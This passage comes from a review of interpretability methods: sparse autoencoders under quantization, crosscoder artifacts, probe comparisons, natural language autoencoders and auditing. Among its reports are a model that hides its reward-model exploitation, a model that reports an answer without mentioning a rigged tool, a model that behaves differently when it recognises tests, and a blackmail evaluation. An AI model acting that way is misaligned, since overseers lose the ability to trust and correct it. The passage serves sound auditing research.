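At 7 bits, the model's perplexity improved, but nearly a fifth of the latents degraded. At 6 bits, almost half degraded, while the perplexity Duan measured rose slightly on short blocks of text and fell by 3.5% with longer context. Comparing the original model with itself gave correlations of exactly 1, so the comparison method did not cause the degradation.

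Gemma's apparent improvements may be misleading, because the original model had a perplexity of 459 on short blocks and 46 with longer context, both very high for this model. Something in the test may have put it at a disadvantage, which rounding may have happened to reduce. Pythia's result is more ordinary but supports the same conclusion. At 7 bits, its perplexity rose by only 2.3%, while 13.7% of its latents degraded.

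The count also depends on the cutoff. At 6 bits, 62% of Pythia's latents survived with a cutoff of 0.9, but 80% would have with a cutoff of 0.8.

Weak latents were the least likely to survive. At 6 bits, 5% of the Gemma latents in the lowest quarter by peak strength survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Rounding adds a small disturbance everywhere, which affects weak latents more. The figures exclude latents that fired on 0.1% of tokens or fewer, which made up more than half of Gemma's dictionary.

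When Duan matched its effect on perplexity, pruning, which compresses a model by setting some weights to zero, damaged mostly the same latents. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found that a latent's survival in a pruned model did not predict how much it mattered to the model's behavior. The number of surviving latents is therefore a poor guide to how much an audit would lose.

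### Why probes seem to survive quantization better

In Duan's separate study of probes, quantization rarely caused a large drop in AUROC. The two findings are compatible, partly because the studies used different kinds of quantization. The probe study used established methods, several of which are designed to limit rounding error. The latent study used simple rounding, and nearly all the latents also survived at 8 bits.

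The test for latents is also stricter. Suppose rounding adds random noise to a tool's readings, with a standard deviation half that of the readings themselves. The correlation between old and new readings is then

1/√(1 + 0.25) ≈ 0.89

so a latent with this much noise would count as degraded. Now add the same relative noise to the harmfulness probe in the earlier worked example. Its AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.88, which Duan would not have counted as a large drop. The probe has only to rank most harmful prompts above most harmless ones, while the latent has to keep nearly the same strength pattern across thousands of tokens.

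A probe also reads a distinction that was strong enough to detect, whereas a dictionary contains many weak latents. Duan did not apply both tests to the same quantized model, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

### Training one autoencoder on two models

A frozen autoencoder can describe an updated model only in terms of directions it learned from the old one. To look for new concepts, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder. In the version that compares two models, it reads the activations of both on the same text and produces a single list of latent strengths z. Each latent j has two directions, one for each model:

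ĥ_base = Σ zⱼ dⱼ_base

ĥ_chat = Σ zⱼ dⱼ_chat

If a latent's base direction is almost zero, the crosscoder uses that latent only to reconstruct the chat model's activations. Researchers interpreted these "chat-only" latents as concepts the model learned during chat training.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the sparsity penalty can produce chat-only latents for concepts that both models have. For each latent, the penalty is a constant λ times the latent's activation strength times the combined length of its two directions.

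One problem is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat activation and 0.3 to the base activation, and the penalty weight λ is 0.8. Representing the base part fully adds 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.3² = 0.09 to the reconstruction error. Training therefore shrinks the base direction to zero, and the concept looks new even though the base model had it.

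The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. With a strength of 1 and directions of length 1, a shared latent has a penalty of λ × (1 + 1). Two separate latents have a penalty of λ × 1 each, so the total is the same and training does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

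### Correcting the crosscoder

To detect these false differences, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. They take a chat-only latent's contribution, strength times chat direction, and find the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and calculate

ν = β_base / β_chat

A value near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its errors identifies the cause. A shrunken concept appears in the errors, while a decoupled one appears in the reconstruction because other latents represent it.

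They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which does not directly reward shortening a direction. It also discourages decoupling, because splitting a shared concept in two uses two of the limited active places instead of one.

On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer, and most of them passed. The researchers also compared equal numbers by taking the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most chat-specific by the length of their directions. More of these passed than of the original crosscoder's 3,176 at every threshold they tried.

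An intervention supported the correction. The researchers added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer its predictions came to those of the real chat model. They ranked the same 3,176 BatchTopK latents by how chat-specific they were, judging by the lengths of their two directions, and tested each half separately. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the more important latents, but ranking by latent scaling nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

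Even the corrected crosscoder captures only part of the difference between the models. Over whole responses, using all its latents closed 59% of the gap between the models, and its reconstruction errors held at least as much information about the chat model's behavior as the latents did. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now activates in different contexts. Some "chat-only" latents could therefore be examples of the drift that Galichin and colleagues describe.

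BatchTopK can also miss real differences. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains that only a limited number of latents can be active, and shared latents tend to fill those places, which may leave none for the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Its method reserves active places for non-shared latents and trains them to predict the difference between the two models' activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) proposes reserving a block of latents for each model and fixing their directions for the other model at zero. This guarantees that the crosscoder uses each of those latents for only one model, but the other model may still have the same concept, so the latents would still need a test such as latent scaling.

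## Do these tools help with real tasks more than simpler ones?

Sparse autoencoders usually sort inputs into known categories no better than an ordinary linear probe does, and often do worse. They have a better record at suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to look for. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, helped software agents find the hidden cause of one model's misbehavior, although many of the specific claims in the descriptions it writes are false.

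Researchers can test a tool on a task without knowing a model's true features, because people can usually agree on whether a prompt is harmful or a passage answers a question. They try both the tool and the best simple method they can find on a task with known answers, then compare the results on new examples. The comparison matters because a tool that finds 80% of harmful prompts is no help if a keyword search finds 85%.

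### Classifying with latents

Researchers had a good reason to expect latents to make better classifiers. A probe on a vector of 4,000 numbers has 4,000 weights to adjust, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. If an autoencoder has a latent for harmful intent, a probe that uses only that latent can't learn that the harmful training prompts also happened to be short, so it should work better on unfamiliar prompts. But if no such latent exists, the probe has to combine latents for topics such as poisons, weapons and hacking, and it will miss a harmful request about something else.

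Latents also have a disadvantage because the autoencoder calculates them from the activation. They can't contain any information the activation lacks, and the imperfect reconstruction suggests they lose some. A probe on latents can do better than a probe on the activation only if using fewer inputs prevents more mistakes than the lost information causes.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder latents with ordinary methods on 113 datasets. They focused on four conditions that make probing difficult, which were few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation examples, first from a list of ordinary methods and then from a list that also included probes on latents. Latents won on some datasets,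 but adding them to the list did not consistently improve results. Latents also seemed useful for spotting bad labels and spurious correlations, but the researchers later got similar results without an autoencoder.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent and tested them on prompts unlike the training ones. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on those prompts. A probe using one sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent couldn't fit its own training data. A probe using about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones, where it was supposed to have the advantage. Autoencoders adapted to chat data closed only about half of the gap.

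Harmful intent might be an unusual case, so it helps to look at another abstract concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied answerability, meaning whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages and questions. In half of these examples, the passage didn't answer the question. They searched about 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 and selected those that individually best predicted which questions had answers. On new SQuAD examples, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and linear probes about 90%.

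The same latents and probes had uneven results on four other datasets. Several latents and the probe did well on equations in which a variable might have no value. On a second set of passages, a few latents matched the probe. On questions about the age of a celebrity who might not exist, a few latents did well and the probe did badly. On yes-or-no questions, the latents did badly. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but did no better than the best single latent on other data.

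Heindrich and colleagues think the problem lies more in the search for latents than in the autoencoder's dictionary. At an earlier layer, they found good latents for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the selection on SQuAD had missed them. This is limited support for autoencoders, because finding those latents required labels from the new datasets, which someone facing an unfamiliar situation wouldn't have. With 131,000 latents to choose from, some will also fit any one dataset by chance.

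### What a negative result shows

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in the online discussion of DeepMind's report that the experiment did not really test sparse autoencoders. In Marks's view, it tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. That could be false even if an autoencoder split activations into understandable concepts with nothing missing, so a probe on a few of those concepts might not generalize better than an ordinary one.

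Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person choose or reject latents after reading what they respond to. In one such experiment, a classifier had to identify people's professions from short biographies, but it had learned from its training data to rely on gender. Researchers looked through the latents and removed those that seemed to be about gender. Unlike most other methods, this required no labeled data that separated gender from profession. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than it had seemed, but still thinks the approach could work where no such shortcut exists. Another participant doubted that this situation would arise often, because developers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

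One of DeepMind's researchers replied that their change of mind also rested on other evidence. Attempts at other tasks had failed, problems such as absorption and missing latents kept appearing, and the successes seemed narrow or contrived. The researcher would have been satisfied with results slightly worse than a linear probe's. But a large gap suggested that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the autoencoder was poor.

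The DeepMind team also trained an ordinary probe, free to use every direction, on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This probe too did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Marks's objection doesn't apply to that test, because the probe was not restricted to a few concepts. The most likely explanation is that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent.

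The labels came from people, whose concept of harm may differ slightly from the model's. A probe trained on those labels learns the human concept, while an autoencoder might find the model's. One commenter suggested predicting what the model will do instead, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. If latents predicted this better than a probe, they would be capturing something about the model that the human labels miss.

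Marks also argues that poor reconstruction is evidence against sparse autoencoders in particular. If a method that doesn't use the model's internals does equally well, Marks concludes instead that the task needed interpretability less than people had thought. Marks draws the same conclusion when most linear probes do equally well, because a probe can sort inputs without anyone understanding the direction it uses.

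### Finding what nobody was looking for

Linear probes need labeled examples, so they aren't an alternative to sparse autoencoders for finding new concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders to look for patterns in text, such as what makes people click on a headline. They trained an autoencoder on vectors that represent the texts, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. They then tested descriptions such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" as hypotheses on other headlines. On real datasets, their method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives and used a tenth to a hundredth of the computing of recent methods based on language models.

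The faults described in earlier sections matter less here. A hypothesis based on a latent's misleading label will probably fail when researchers test it. If the autoencoder misses a concept, they lose one idea but don't conclude that the concept is absent. However, these findings are about headlines and readers, so they don't show that an autoencoder can reveal what a language model is doing.

Evidence from inside models is more mixed. In *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a set of preliminary notes, Anthropic researchers still called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool." Sparse autoencoders have helped in auditing games, where investigators have to discover a hidden objective that researchers deliberately trained into a model, but Marks points out that searching the training data by meaning was also a good method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that later auditing agents succeeded with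 an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one trained without the incriminating documents. The first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching those documents.

### Describing activations in words

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, replace the list of latents with a written description. They have two parts, both built from copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of the vector for an ordinary word and writes a text z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only that text and produces a vector ĥ. Training tries to minimize the average of

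‖h − ĥ‖²

so the description has to carry enough information to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two parts as follows:

1. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one.
2. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. At this stage, the reconstructions explained about 30–40% of the variance.
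3. The verbalizer then wrote its own descriptions and received a higher reward the closer ĥ came to h. A penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from normal writing.
4. Meanwhile, the reconstructor kept learning from the new descriptions. By the end, explained variance had reached 0.6–0.8.

This procedure does not reward descriptions for being true. The two parts could learn a code in which "kettle" stands for a harmful request and "banana" for a harmless one, and the reconstruction would be just as good. In some early runs that skipped the summaries, the text became garbled while explained variance rose. The summaries give the verbalizer a readable style to start from, but they are Claude's guesses about how a model thinks, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

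The researchers tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Explained variance dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the descriptions' ordinary meaning. Individual sentences can still be false, because a false sentence can also help the reconstructor. For example, if a passage is about Korean royal history, a description that names a chronicle the passage never mentions may help the reconstructor produce roughly the right vector.

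The verbalizer made this mistake with the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a Korean historical record. Such errors are common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training, while the writing got worse. Claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be useful for checking individual claims.

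All these checks cover statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. The descriptions are most interesting when they concern something that isn't in the text, such as a suspicion or a plan, but the error rate for those descriptions is unknown. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may add a plausible inference that the activation doesn't contain. Probes and sparse autoencoders are much less able to add information in this way.

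### Checking the descriptions by other methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a distressed message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples are strong confirmation because they are evidence that doesn't depend on the tool.

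In another case, the researchers asked the model to do a calculation whose answer was 491, using a code-execution tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. To check, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how latents influence one another and the output. It showed that latents for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. A sparse autoencoder was useful here for testing an explanation, although the explanation itself came from the descriptions.

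The researchers also edited descriptions to steer the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the activation. The model switched to rhymes such as "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the vector from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on the older Haiku 3.5 at a different layer. These results support the idea that the description captured part of a plan, but they don't show that it described the plan accurately.

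Evaluation awareness is harder to confirm, because nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers checked whether the readings moved in the expected direction. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if the description of any sampled token mentioned being tested. This happened in 4% of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its written output. Steering the model toward or away from evaluation awareness moved the readings in the same direction, and making the prompts more realistic tended to lower them.

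The percentages mean little, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. If each of a transcript's 50 descriptions had an independent 1% chance of mentioning testing by mistake, and one mention were enough, 39% of transcripts would count as showing awareness (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The method can also miss awareness. In an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own writing did.

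The researchers did not compare these readings with those of a simpler tool. They suggest that a linear probe, or asking the model afterward whether the conversation was a test, might also work. They prefer their own method to asking the model because it could answer dishonestly, or work out the answer only when asked.

### Auditing a misaligned model

A more demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included invented research about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To succeed, an auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just that it added chocolate to recipes.

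| What the agent could search | Effect of adding a natural language autoencoder | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training data | Found the root cause more often | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Found the root cause more often | No reliable improvement |
| Only the pretraining data, which contained the invented research | No improvement, because search already worked well | No reliable improvement |

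In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found a description that mentioned known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. Natural language autoencoders mainly helped agents see what the biases had in common, and did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found.

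The researchers trained both tools only on general text, so neither learned from the invented documents directly. But the natural language autoencoder began as a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on them, so it might have recalled their contents instead of reading them from the activation. Such recall would still help an auditor, but it would make the result weaker evidence that the tool reads activations accurately. The choice of layer also mattered, since a version that read a later layer did not mention reward models at all. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change was justified because the old rule undervalued some correct reports, but it probably favored their tool. All the results come from one artificially misaligned model.

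The amount of computation required limits how widely anyone can use the method. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. A linear probe could check the same transcript with one dot product per token.

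### Where researchers now stand

Fully reverse-engineering models is no longer the main goal of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained the decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They now choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on a "proxy task", a concrete test where success would be evidence of progress toward the larger goal. They regret spending much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders, because nobody knew what a better score implied. They do not claim that more ambitious work is useless or should stop.

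In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that simple methods can work better than complex ones. His main example of the pragmatic approach was a problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behavior in the company's existing tests, but partly because it could tell that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, misaligned behavior appeared about 8% of the time.

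*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that judging interpretability against simple baselines favors work that improves a metric, whether or not it produces understanding. It argues that natural language autoencoders, judged by the understanding they produce, fail in two ways: nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbalizer can invent the thoughts an auditor wants to monitor. The auditing result counts against the claim that they fail as practical tools, but it does not answer the objection about understanding.

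Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's team used to aim mainly at a full account of the mechanisms inside models. In the year before this December 2026 update, it shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalize. Lindsey's reasons are urgent and practical, and they concern the need for better tools rather than the reliability of existing ones. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch less. Investigators of recent incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, have also needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

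Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford University, thinks interpretability researchers agonize over their methods and minor setbacks more than any other group in AI. He observes that when research on post-training (the stage after a model has learned to predict text) ran into problems with contaminated data, people in that field carried on without declaring a crisis. Potts helped develop AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders steered models less well than simple methods did, though a later paper argues that they can beat those methods. He still thinks researchers abandoned sparse autoencoders too abruptly, after adopting them without enough evidence. Researchers pursued complete reverse-engineering for only about four years, and Potts thinks it might reasonably take 40 or even 400. But he agrees that smaller, practical goals make more sense for people whose main concern is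 safety.

Some researchers still want a full account of how models work and think it may be closer than their colleagues believe. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image classifier, had a clear meaning, and researchers took this as a sign of superposition. Cammarata instead blames ordinary design problems and weak tools. After later improvements to the design, with the same network size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that most neurons in much larger models are understandable too.

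If this is right, researchers could study a network's neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. That would remove the problem of retrained autoencoders finding different latents, because the neurons are part of the model. But a neuron that is easy to interpret can still have a wrong or incomplete label, as latents often do. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and other researchers have responded with both praise and skepticism.
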